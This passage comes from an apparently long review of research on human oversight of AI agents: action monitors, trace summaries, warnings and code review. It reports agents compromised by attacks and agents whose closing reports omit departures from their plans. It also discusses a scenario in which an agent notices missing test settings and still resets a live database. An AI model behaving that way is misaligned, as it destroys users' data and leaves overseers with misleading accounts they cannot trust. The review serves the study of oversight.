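The monitor tracks where each file came from. If the agent writes a new file $z'$ after reading the inputs $z_1, \ldots, z_k$, the new file's recorded ancestry $\mathcal{L}(z')$ includes everything in the ancestry of those inputs:

$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}(z_i)$

The monitor therefore treats `report.csv` as containing the raw invoice rows, whatever the agent calls it. It then compares the pending action with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when its record is incomplete, so that it doesn't treat missing evidence as a sign that the action is safe.

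Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 unsafe requests and 120 matching harmless ones. It detected 107 of the unsafe requests (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alarms on the harmless requests and returned "unknown" for two. Cumulative violations were also harder for the monitor. It caught 69 of 80, compared with 38 of 40 local violations. Without the links between files, it caught 48 of the 80, and without any memory of earlier steps it caught 16. When the researchers withheld part of the event record, it caught 51. Real tools may often leave such gaps, for instance when a script changes files the monitor cannot observe.

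The same monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In tests with two small open models as agents, blocking both violations and unknowns cut the number of runs with a successful attack from 52 to 6 of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. These results come from scripted scenarios with a complete event record. When the record was incomplete, the agents finished only 76.7% of harmless runs.

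If the monitor can recognize most violations by itself, there is less reason to ask a person about them. Hossain and colleagues suggest that it should block clear violations and send unknown cases to the user, along with an explanation of what evidence is missing. But it can enforce only the restrictions the user has stated. Mira never told her agent to leave the live database alone, so the monitor would have had no rule to check the reset against.

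Hossain and colleagues propose a further experiment on the summaries, in which they would deliberately make some statements wrong or incomplete and measure whether reviewers noticed.

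## Following a browser agent through its action log and live view

An approval prompt covers one action at a time. People who give an agent a longer task often do something else while it works, then return and have to decide whether to trust the result. A browser agent, which carries out tasks on web pages by clicking, typing and scrolling, usually provides a written trace and a picture of the browser to help them decide.

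Magentic-UI, a browser agent from Microsoft Research, has a typical layout. A text panel shows the task, the steps of the agent's plan, a line for each action, and a summary of each step. The summaries stay visible when the user collapses the actions. A second panel shows the browser live and keeps screenshots taken at regular intervals. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. When the agent has finished, a final answer appears.

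Magentic-UI stops for approval before an action the user can't undo, but almost everything else on the display requires no response. If the agent can't find a price and uses an estimate instead, the log shows this in one line among many, and the user can accept the answer without reading that line.

### Errors that people missed in the full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this layout. Each had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before. In the first study, the researchers had participants run three tasks at once to encourage them to switch between tasks.

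The easiest task was to add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant order, and one of nine attempts went wrong. In that attempt, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries, and the trace listed three items as added to the cart. The trace was short enough to read, and the participant read it and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two items.

The second task was to find all the appetizers with tuna on a recipe website. Five of ten attempts gave a wrong result, usually because the agent had not scrolled down to the appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible on the page. The clue to this error was the missing scroll, which has no entry in a trace because a trace lists only the actions the agent took.

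In the third task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of twelve attempts went wrong. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay less. Only two participants noticed this assumption. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

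These counts describe the person and the agent together, so a wrong result doesn't always mean that the person overlooked something. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and remarked that this defeated the point, but discounted the problem, adding, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another noticed that the list of tuna recipes was one short but thought five was probably enough, which was a looser standard than the researchers used. Both had already noticed the problem, so a more visible warning would not have helped them.

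Many participants looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if the answer seemed unlikely. This saves time, but it can miss an estimated price, which looks as plausible as a real one. Participants also found the trace repetitive and hard to return to after a break. Similarly, some practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave up following displayed reasoning.

### Three ways to shorten the trace

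Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed three summaries and tested them on twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study.

The flowchart showed the main actions in boxes joined by arrows, with a frame around any action that the agent repeated, such as looking up reviews for each of six hikes. The citation design was a short paragraph that justified the answer and described how the agent had reached it, with names and actions underlined. The specification had one list of requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and another of assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family did not want guests on its museum membership.

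In all three designs, clicking part of the summary opened the relevant screenshots with the important passage highlighted in yellow, and the full trace was also available. Participants saw a finished task and decided whether the answer was right, wrong or impossible to confirm.

| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
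| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Users judged wrong answers most accurately with the specification, but they took more than two minutes longer, so some of the advantage may come from the extra checking time. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements. Each design had its own set of tasks, only two of which had wrong answers. If the flowchart's two were harder, that alone could explain the gap.

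#### Why a reasonable process persuaded people

Six of the twelve participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable," and added that they might have done the same.

The aquarium task illustrates why this is weak evidence. A sensible method is to look up the daily prices, multiply by four visits, look up the pass prices and subtract. A flowchart of that method looks the same whether the agent found the child's price or guessed it, so a user checking the order of the steps would not see a mistake within one of them. A reasonable plan does rule out some errors, such as omitting a requirement. With the process in view, one participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child.

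Visible evidence also persuaded people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display had supporting evidence for every criterion they could think of. When several screenshots supported one claim, some participants opened only a few of them. Several believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which studies oversight of coding agents, likewise found that users are often unaware of lapses in their checking.

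*Critical or Compliant?* (2025), an experiment on displayed reasoning, similarly found that participants who agreed with the model's conclusion and trusted it more were less likely to detect flaws in its reasoning. They rarely detected a missing step. Readers may fill in a missing step without noticing because it seems obvious. People often read efficient summaries this way, and it works well unless the error is in the missing step.

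The specification left out the agent's process, and some participants found it disconnected from what the agent had done. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation design. They ranked the original Magentic-UI display last for general preference but first for checking an answer, because it had the most detail.

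### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement now had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the evidence was missing, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption scrolled to the relevant trace line and screenshot. The comparison display had the same trace and screenshots without these additions.

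Twelve new participants used both displays, judging four finished tasks with each. Two of the four answers were wrong. Participants could also search the web themselves, and the researchers asked them to judge each task in about five minutes.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations:

$g = J \cdot \dfrac{\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{plain}}}{s}$

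Here $\bar{x}$ is the average score with each display, $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and $J$, which is slightly below 1, corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Plain trace | New display | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
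| Time, when participants caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1–7), when they missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |
| Confidence (1–7), when they accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |

Participants who caught an error did so about 41 seconds faster with the new display. However, the interval for that difference includes zero, and the time saved across all answers was much smaller.

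Participants made 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the new display and 35 with the plain trace, but the small gain probably did not come from catching more errors. Nobody using the new display rejected a right answer, so the 37 correct judgements were 24 right answers accepted and 13 wrong answers caught. The published averages for the plain trace fit 22 right answers accepted and 13 wrong answers caught. Participants therefore seem to have missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display.

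People were more confident in their mistakes with the new display. With the plain trace, those who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less confident than those who accepted a right one (3.64 compared with 5.05), and their doubt could have prompted them to look again. With the new display, that doubt had largely gone, and those who accepted a wrong answer were about as confident as those who accepted a right one (4.82 and 4.71).

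The lower end of the interval for this effect is 0.01, and the averages come from about 11 judgements on each side, some by the same people. The result needs repeating with a larger group before anyone treats it as established. But it fits the explanations people gave in the second study, where orderly evidence made them feel they had checked.

The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers placed them by hand and deliberately followed the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even if the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met it. Ticking a highlighted claim adds no evidence, but it can look like an independent check. One participant complained that a tick made the system seem "100% confident". In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, confidence matched accuracy better with the ledger, whose statements were all true.

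Participants also tended to check what was easy to check. They redid the arithmetic or compared a screenshot with the text beside it, and missed an error elsewhere. A person who finds that the sum is right may feel more confident about the whole answer, although correct arithmetic on a guessed price still gives a wrong result.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative web pages

In those three studies, the agent made mistakes without being deliberately misled. Web pages can also contain dark patterns, which are features designed to mislead, such as a box already ticked to share the visitor's personal data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether people avoid dark patterns more often when they supervise an agent than when they browse for themselves.

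The 22 participants each did eight tasks alone and supervised eight others. The tasks involved shopping, social media and video websites, and each site contained one of 16 dark patterns. In the supervised tasks, participants watched a recording of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, that showed its written plan in one panel and its actions in the other. They could pause the recording, approve the agent's actions by letting it continue, or object by skipping the task. The researchers didn't tell them that the study was about manipulation.

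Tang and colleagues report that supervision reduced the number of people caught by the dark pattern in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show a reduction in only ten. In four others, everyone avoided the dark pattern both alone and while supervising, and in the remaining two, participants did worse while supervising. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person changes a rate by roughly nine percentage points.

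The comparison also mixes the effect of supervision with the effect of using Operator. When Operator did the same tasks without a supervisor, it avoided the manipulation in 11 of them. A supervisor who let the agent continue would therefore have scored well on those tasks. In the other five, Operator stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so these are the tasks that tested the supervisor's judgement.

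| Manipulation | Avoided alone | Avoided while supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Settings chosen in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusing wording | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Registration that only seemed compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |

Supervision still looks useful here, since four of the five rates rose. Part of the benefit may come from Operator's pauses, because participants almost always examined an action when the agent asked them about it.

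Participants also often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Stopping protected them even if they had not recognized the manipulation. But every website in the experiment was manipulative, so the experiment can't show how many harmless tasks they would have stopped too.

#### A narrower view of the page

Participants said they noticed no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks and 59% of the tasks they did alone. With 176 answers in each condition, this seven-point difference could easily be due to chance. The interviews give a clearer idea of how supervision might reduce awareness.

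Four participants said they had looked only at the product the agent selected, and so missed emotional appeals or scarcity claims attached to other products. Two inspected only the browser tab the agent had opened. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then went back to the website, saw that the bags might be too small, and said they would not have bought them.

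Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunneling. It differs from habituation because it can happen on the first task, and from automation complacency because the supervisor may be watching closely. She is watching the agent's path, but the information she needs is elsewhere on the page. A brighter warning in the trace would help only if the agent had detected the problem and recorded it there.

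The two panels also made supervision harder. Eight participants said they switched back and forth between them and often missed actions because the display changed so quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had chosen something, for instance that it had picked a product because it was the cheapest. Operator, Browser Use (a framework for building browser agents) and Claude's computer-use agent all split the screen this way at the time, according to Tang and colleagues. However, the evidence that the layout raised mental load comes from interviews, and nobody in the study used a different layout.

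Tang and colleagues suggest marking the agent's reasons and actions on the web page itself, so users don't have to look away from it. They also propose that confirmation requests show which parts of the page the agent inspected and which alternatives it considered. This could reveal an option the user would otherwise never see. They didn't test either idea.

### Noticing that the agent has been compromised

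An attacker can also turn the agent against its user by interfering with what it reads, what it remembers or the tools it uses. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied how often users notice such attacks. Each of the 303 participants did three of nine ordinary tasks with an agent, such as choosing a job candidate, planning a trip or answering e-mail. An attack had compromised the agent in every task.

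The researchers gave each participant one of three kinds of warning. The first was a general notice at the start of the experiment. The second was a small icon and reminder beside every response from the agent. The third was a dialog that appeared when the agent's output was suspicious and stopped the work until the participant acknowledged it. Afterwards, they asked participants whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable.

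| Warning | Noticed something |
|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 8.6% |
| Reminder beside each response | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% |

The ranking matches the browser experiments, where the active warnings protected more people than the passive one. But the reminder did almost as well as the alert without interrupting anyone. It was on the screen whenever the agent responded, whereas only 24% of the people who got the initial notice said they had seen it. Much of the improvement may come from showing the warning at the right moment.

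These rates include people who answered "unsure", and someone could have said yes simply because an alert appeared. The share who also described the attack correctly is harder to inflate this way. It was 2.7% with the initial notice and 17.2% with the alert, so the alert seems to have helped people identify the problem as well as suspect one. The study had no tasks with an uncompromised agent, so it can't show how often people would have been suspicious for no reason.

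The sizes of the three groups are uncertain, because Li and colleagues say they randomly assigned 101, 103 and 99 people, but their tables give 183, 60 and 60. With either set of numbers, the difference between the initial notice and the alert is probably too large to be due to chance, but the five-point difference between the reminder and the alert could be due to chance.

#### When an interruption was not enough

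Participants in that group had to acknowledge the alert before they could continue, yet they reported nothing unusual in three quarters of their responses. Failure to see the alert therefore cannot be the main reason. Most people evidently saw it and then either didn't find the problem or decided there wasn't one.

The benefit of the alert depended on the task. For a web search, 9.8% of people noticed something with the initial notice and 50% with the alert. For a cover letter, the figures were 6.3% and 40%. For the trip and e-mail tasks, only 15% noticed something with the alert. Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking. A person can read a cover letter in a minute and see that something is wrong, but checking a travel price means searching for the same journey elsewhere. The explanation is plausible, but judging from the percentages, only about 20 people saw the alert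 in each task.

Among people who missed the attack, those who had seen the reminder or the alert often reported trusting the agent more afterwards. One said that the alert, which was meant to make users wary, "improved my overall sense of safety". They apparently took the warnings as a sign of a well-built system. The green ticks in the new Magentic-UI display may have reassured people in the same way.

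Participants who rated themselves more confident of spotting problems with AI did no better than the less confident, noticing something in 8.0% of cases compared with 8.9%. Participants with technical expertise did slightly worse than others with every kind of warning. Some participants said they checked only the agent's first few actions and trusted the rest, so they could miss an error at the end of a long task.

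### Between a long trace and a short summary

A full trace may contain evidence of an error among so many other lines that nobody finds it. A summary is short enough to read, but its writer has to decide what to leave out. If the agent writes the summary, the agent may omit a mistake because it never recognized it as one.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how much coding agents leave out of their final messages by comparing them with the software's log of tool calls in thousands of real sessions. On average, a final message referred to 9.4% of the logged actions. When a language model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the message alone, it scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match.

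Most of this omission occurs because messages make far fewer claims than sessions have actions. The median session had 59 actions and the median message made four claims, which can cover at most 7% of the actions if each claim matches one. Nobody would want a message that mentioned all 59, so we can't tell from this figure whether agents leave out the actions that matter. Messages from sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more than others, so a user can't count on a bad session having an unusually thin summary.

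A second measure comes closer to the problem. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the agent's stated plan *P*, the log *L* and the final message *R* to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running a command. They then calculated

$\text{Rep} = \dfrac{\text{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \dfrac{\text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$

where LCS is the length of the longest sequence of types that appears in both records in the same order, and |*R*| is the length of the message's sequence. A positive value means that the message resembles the plan more than it resembles what the agent did. The value was zero in the median session, but it rose as the agent departed further from its plan (the correlation was 0.55).

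Some of that rise follows from the definition. The value can be positive only when the agent departs from the plan, because if the agent carries out every planned step in order, any sequence that fits the plan also fits the log. The result is still consistent with a real tendency for messages to drift back towards the plan, which would hide the departures a supervisor needs to know about. A user who judges the agent by whether its process was reasonable would then be relying on an account that is tidier than what the agent did.

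The choice of display matters less when people can easily check the answer. *ReTrace* (2025) tested ways to visualize a model's reasoning in a small study. Participants judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the raw text and 16 or 17 with the visual versions. The questions had clear, easily verified answers. Li and colleagues' alerts also worked best where checking was easy. For a browser agent, these results suggest putting less effort into describing the process and more into showing the user the evidence, such as the cart or the page with the price.

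That approach works for claims the agent has made, but not for things it failed to look for. In the third Magentic-UI study, every participant said the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task. One pointed out that they could check particular facts but not whether the search was complete. The specification's list of assumptions partly addresses this, since a single line such as "used an estimated child price" shows the user where to look. Participants liked the assumptions, and one preferred the specification because it was the only one of the three summaries that showed what the agent could not find.

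The researchers wrote those lists by hand. A working product would need software to pick out the few consequential choices in a long run, including any that the agent did not mention. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark for such software. It tests whether automated monitors can find assumptions and departures from instructions that the user was never told about, and whether they can point to evidence the user can check.

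## Warnings in terminal output, beside diffs and in the agent's messages

Software that can pick out the one risky assumption in a long agent run could show it to the user in the terminal output, beside a line of a diff, in an approval prompt or in the agent's last message. Programmers dealt with warnings in several of these places long before agents, because compilers, which turn source code into something a computer can run, print errors and warnings as they work.

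### Errors that people read and still got wrong

Barik, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Do Developers Read Compiler Error Messages?*, tracked the eyes of 56 software engineering students as they repaired ten faults in a Java library. The students averaged 1.4 years of professional experience. They worked in Eclipse, an editor that displays the text of an error in three places: a pane at the bottom of the screen, a pop-up that opens from an icon in the margin, and Quick Fix, which opens from the red wavy line under the faulty code and also offers repairs.

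Depending on the task, 13–25% of the students' fixations (the moments when the eye rests on one spot) fell on the error messages, a large share for messages that are often a single sentence. Another 65–80% fell on the code. The average fixation lasted 419 milliseconds on an error message and 394 on code, compared with 275 in earlier measurements of people silently reading English. Fixations are usually longer on harder text, so the students were probably reading the messages and not just clicking on them to jump to the code.

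Position seems to have mattered even though the wording was largely the same. The pane, which was always open, received 9–19% of fixations, Quick Fix at most 10%, and the margin pop-up at most 2%. Students chose where to look, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that people read text already on the screen much more than text they have to open.

Students who returned to an error message more often were less likely to repair the fault correctly, but the relationship was weak ($R^2=0.16$, where 1 would be a perfect prediction). The analysis also pooled ten tasks of very different difficulty, so a hard fault could have caused both the returns and the failure. Wrong answers took about 20 seconds longer than right ones, so carelessness is a poor explanation for them.

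In one task, the researchers had deleted a method from a parent class, and the compiler reported it as missing from two child classes. Only one student repaired the parent class, while 49 added the method to the child classes, where the compiler had reported the errors. Four did not finish. Barik and colleagues think it plausible that students would have found the right repair if the message had named the parent class. A warning's position therefore attracts attention and also indicates where the problem is, sometimes incorrectly.

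These students knew that every task contained an error, and they had a sheet listing everywhere a message could appear, so the study shows how people use error messages they are looking for. Mira had no reason to look for the warning in her terminal output, which came from a command that otherwise worked.

### The same reports as a list and as review comments

A static analyser examines source code without running it and reports likely faults. At first, Facebook ran its analyser, Infer, overnight on its whole Android codebase. The Infer team picked out 20–30 reports and assigned each to the developer who seemed best able to fix the fault, but the developers fixed almost none.

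The team then had Infer check each change when a developer submitted it for review and post its findings as comments in the review tool. Developers fixed more than 70% of these findings. The analysis and its rate of false alarms, which the team believed was below 20%, had not changed.

Visibility can't explain much of this, because the first group of developers had received their reports personally. They gave two other reasons. A developer who gets a report about old code has to put aside her current problem and recall a different one, whereas an author whose change is under review is already thinking about that code. A comment on a new change is also more likely to concern the person who receives it, because she usually caused the problem, while a fault found overnight may come from someone who has left the company.

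However, the two sets of reports probably differed in more than position. Infer's review comments normally cover only faults that the change introduces, while the nightly list included faults that had been in the app for some time. In a survey described in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018), developers who met an error while compiling considered 74% of the issues real problems. Those who received a fix for the same kind of issue in code already checked in considered only 21% real, presumably because testing and review had already caught the worst ones. The sample of 20–30 Infer reports is small, and some of the improvement may have the same cause, but that alone is unlikely to explain a rise from almost nothing to over 70%.

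Early warnings also take less time to act on. According to Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021), engineers can fix a defect in minutes if they learn of it while writing the code, in hours if they learn of it during review, and in days once it has reached production. Part of that increase may be because the defects that reach production are probably harder to find and fix.

### How many false warnings each place can bear

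Google's experience shows that moving warnings into code review isn't enough to make developers act on them. Between 2006 and 2011, the company tried three ways of showing developers the results of FindBugs, an analyser for Java. It first built a dashboard, which few people used because it was outside their normal work. It then filed the warnings as bug reports. During a company-wide week of repairs in 2009, engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings and fixed only 640, although many of the rest described real but unimportant faults. Finally, Google posted the warnings as comments during code review, an approach that worked for Facebook. It dropped these comments in 2011, partly because too many false alarms had made developers lose confidence in them.

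Sadowski and colleagues count false alarms in an unusual way. An *effective false positive* is a warning that a developer sees but does nothing useful about. If developers see *s* warnings and act on *a* of them, the rate of effective false positives is

$E = 1 - \dfrac{a}{s}$

A warning about a real fault counts as false if the developer doesn't understand it. Assuming that developers saw every report, *E* was close to 100% for Infer's nightly reports and below 30% for its review comments, although the analysis was identical. *E* therefore depends on where a warning appears as well as on the warning itself.

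Google later set a different limit for each place:

| | Compiler error | Comment during code review |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Stops the build | Lets the author continue, but the reviewer sees it too |
| Effective false positives allowed | None | Up to 10% |
| Subject | Only whether the code is correct | Also style and simplification |
| Repair | Easy, and automatic where possible | May take time and thought |

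The 10% limit was somewhat arbitrary at first, though Sadowski and colleagues say it suits developers and matches the cutoff at other companies. Before Google turned a check into a compiler error, it fixed every existing case in its codebase, so developers would see the error only when they had just caused it.

The table omits compiler warnings that appear in terminal output without stopping the build, the kind Mira missed, because Google's developers ignored them. By January 2018, Google's C++ and Java builds no longer displayed these warnings by default. Google made each finding either an error or a review comment instead.

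An agent tool could use similar limits, but it would also need a separate count of how often each warning was right, because *E* measures whether people respond to a warning, not whether it is correct. Google can retire a check that developers ignore because other checks and reviewers may catch the same fault. An agent tool that retired every ignored warning could remove a correct one about a live database because users had stopped reading or didn't know what `.env` was.

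### When the user can still act

A developer who starts a build herself is usually waiting for its output and knows what she just changed. When an agent runs it, the output arrives while she is doing something else, and it concerns code she didn't write. Even if the warning is visible, she is in much the same position as the Facebook developers who received reports from the overnight run.

Mira's session shows how much a warning's timing matters. Suppose the tool gave her the same warning, "no test database configured, using DATABASE_URL from .env", in four different places.

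| Place | When she could read it | What she could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the line in the diff (request 31) | While reviewing the new script | Have the agent change the script |
| Terminal output (request 39) | As the trial run scrolled past | Remember it and deny the next request |
| Approval prompt (request 40) | While deciding on the reset | Deny the request |
| The agent's closing message | After the reset | Restore last night's backup |

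She can fix the problem with the least effort at the diff and most directly at the prompt, where the warning appears next to the decision it affects. She could also save the database by acting on the terminal line, but only if she connected it with a request that had not yet arrived.

The agent also reads terminal output and can act on a warning before the user sees it. In this example, it could have stopped at request 39 and asked Mira for a test database. The trace shows that it noticed the missing settings and went ahead, so her safety depended on where the tool displayed that fact.

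### What agent tools fold away

Long output pushes earlier lines off the screen, so tools shorten it. Claude Code, for example, folds long command output and shows a count of the hidden lines. A rule based only on length hides warnings along with everything else. If a tool displayed only 10 of the 200 lines from Mira's trial run, a warning at a random position would have a 5% chance of staying visible. Keeping the last lines works better for errors, which often come at the end, but it can hide configuration warnings, which tend to come near the start.

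Agents can also start other agents, called subagents, for part of the work. Anthropic's *Changelog* for version 2.1.251 of Claude Code states that people following a session remotely can watch a foreground subagent's tool calls but see only the status of a background subagent, the default. A warning in a background subagent's terminal output would not reach them unless an agent passed it on. In the same version, each progress line from a subagent replaces the one before it, so these lines push less of the other text out of view.

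Some tools display a detail briefly and then remove it. A user of the code editor Cursor reported in a forum thread, *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*, that the file's name appeared while the agent was reading the file and then disappeared, leaving only the word "Read". Cursor's staff suspected a conflict with an add-on. Whatever the cause, a user who looked a moment too late would have missed the name.

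In May 2026, developers at workshops in London said that the latest versions of Claude Code no longer displayed text about the agent's ongoing reasoning, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report. If so, even a careful user would not see a sentence like "No test settings found" in the default display.

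According to Anthropic, since October 30, 2026, Claude Code's list of recently blocked tool calls has not let users approve a call that they can't read in full, even if it is cut off only because the terminal window is too short. Users can still approve a fully displayed call without reading it.

### The dispute over "Read 4 files"

In early 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's display to show a count of the files the agent was reading, such as "Read 4 files", instead of their names. Tessl, a company that sells tools for coding agents, said the loss mattered because file names help developers steer the agent and catch mistakes early.

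Users on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, explained how they had used the file names. One had often interrupted the agent to give it more context after seeing which files it was reading. Another worked on a large codebase where files with "payment" in their names could belong to entirely different parts of the business, and wanted to check the names in the first three seconds before moving on to other work. Others asked what use the number of files was supposed to be.

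Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied in the thread as bcherny. He wrote that the agent could work unattended for less than 30 seconds when the tool came out, but that it now often ran for minutes, hours or days, and users complained that the output overwhelmed them. Anthropic's staff had tried the condensed display for more than a month before its release. Cherny said that most users preferred it but that the company had "missed the mark for a subset of our users".

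Anthropic kept the condensed display as the default and changed verbose mode, which had previously shown much more. Verbose mode now added the file paths, but users still needed a keyboard shortcut to see the agent's thinking and the output of subagents. Some users in the thread still rejected the change because they expected verbose mode to show as much text as before. Cherny agreed that Anthropic should probably have renamed the setting. After a user complained that the shortcut showed only the last four messages in detail, he promised to show more of them and to improve the output from subagents.

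Neither side reported how many mistakes the file names had helped people catch. Cherny gave no figures for the preference, and people who write long complaints about a display aren't typical users. Most users could well prefer a shorter display while some of them miss more errors with it.

Better warnings would not solve one problem raised in the complaints. The agent had opened the wrong payments folder, and only a person who knew the business could tell. The clue was a file name, which a filter that kept only lines containing "warning" or "error" would have removed. When the interface folds the output, that person has to open the details to find the clue, and she has little reason to do so unless she already suspects a mistake. The students using Eclipse looked far less at the pop-ups they had to open than at the pane in front of them.

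### A risk mentioned in the closing message

When an agent finishes, it usually writes a message about what it did, often noting that the tests pass. Suppose Mira's agent ended with a four-paragraph message about the repaired tests, and the third paragraph included "No test database was configured, so I used the default connection." That sentence is a passive warning. A passive pop-up protected people no better than no warning in the shopping experiment by Egelman and colleagues.

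Unlike that pop-up, the closing message stays on the screen and arrives when the work has stopped, so it doesn't interrupt someone typing a password. People probably look at it too, since many participants in the Magentic-UI studies relied mainly on the final answer. This evidence is indirect, because someone can read an answer without taking in a caveat in the middle of it. Researchers could test whether people read the caveat by tracking their eyes, as Barik and colleagues did, or by asking them afterwards what the message had warned about.

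More people may come to depend on these messages as they run more agents. In June 2026, Cherny said he had been managing "maybe a few hundred" agents that morning, and *The Man Behind Anthropic's Claude Code Hasn't Written a Line of Code* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Cherny reviews summaries of their changes. If 300 agents each sent one message that took 30 seconds to read, reading them all would take two and a half hours. Someone with that much to read will skim, and could easily miss a risk mentioned in the third paragraph of a message.

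Even with a single agent, the length and style of its messages can keep users from noticing a warning. In August 2026, the loudest complaint on two Reddit forums for Claude users was that developers could not read what the model Opus 5 wrote, according to the newsletter The Daily Claude (2026). Anthropic released a "Concise" output style the same day. Shorter messages should make a warning easier to find, but an agent that cuts its message from four paragraphs to one may also cut the sentence about the default connection.

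A tool could reduce this problem by reserving a fixed space at the top of the message for anything the agent assumed or could not check, and leaving it empty when there is nothing to report. Google's limits suggest that this space would stay useful only if most of the entries deserved action. If an action can't be undone, a warning in the closing message comes too late, however visible it is. The agent would have to raise the risk before the tool call, in the approval prompt or in a question that stops the work.

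## Reviewing an agent's code: passing tests, visible failures and repeated review

After the reset, Mira's tests would probably pass, because they needed a clean database. Her agent could then truthfully report in its closing message that all the tests pass, even though the customers' orders are gone. Mira would see the test result, but she might wrongly take it as a sign that everything else is fine too.

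*Looks Fine to Me* measured how often programmers make this mistake. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each used a coding agent to write six short functions for tasks such as adding up members' bills or removing duplicates from a waiting list.

### Correct code, silent defects and visible failures

The screen had a code editor, a panel for giving the agent instructions and reading its replies, a set of automated checks, and an area where participants could run the code on their own examples. They could reopen the list of requirements at any time. The agent wrote its changes straight into the file, so participants didn't have to approve a diff. A function had to pass the checks before participants could submit it, but the researchers told them beforehand that the checks covered only basic functionality.

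| Condition | Agent's first version | Checks | How a participant could find the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | Correct | Pass | There was none |
| Silent defect | Wrong | Pass | By reading the code or testing the right case |
| Visible failure | Wrong | Fail | From a comment that came with the failed checks |

Each participant met every condition twice, once in each of two rounds.

One silent defect was in the billing function, which was supposed to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored refunds too. For a member who paid $40 and was refunded $40, it gave a total of $40 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose the error, nor would testing a cancelled charge, which the code handled correctly. To find it, a participant had to test a refund or spot the mistake in the editor.

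In the visible-failure version of the same task, the function returned nothing and the checks failed. The failure held participants up whether or not they had been paying attention, as a hard stop does in a hospital's ordering system.

### Where the checking stopped

Participants repaired 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In all but six cases, they did some checking beyond what was required. The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

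| How far the participant got | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but not for any particular fault | 23 |
| Tested a particular risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Got a result that exposed the defect, but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect, but didn't successfully repair it | 4 |
| Repaired the defect | 28 |

In most of the misses, participants never produced a result that showed the defect. Many ran the supplied example again or asked the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for. The faulty code was in the editor the whole time, but nothing drew attention to it. Only five cases resemble an overlooked or misunderstood warning, in which the evidence appeared but the participant didn't understand it.

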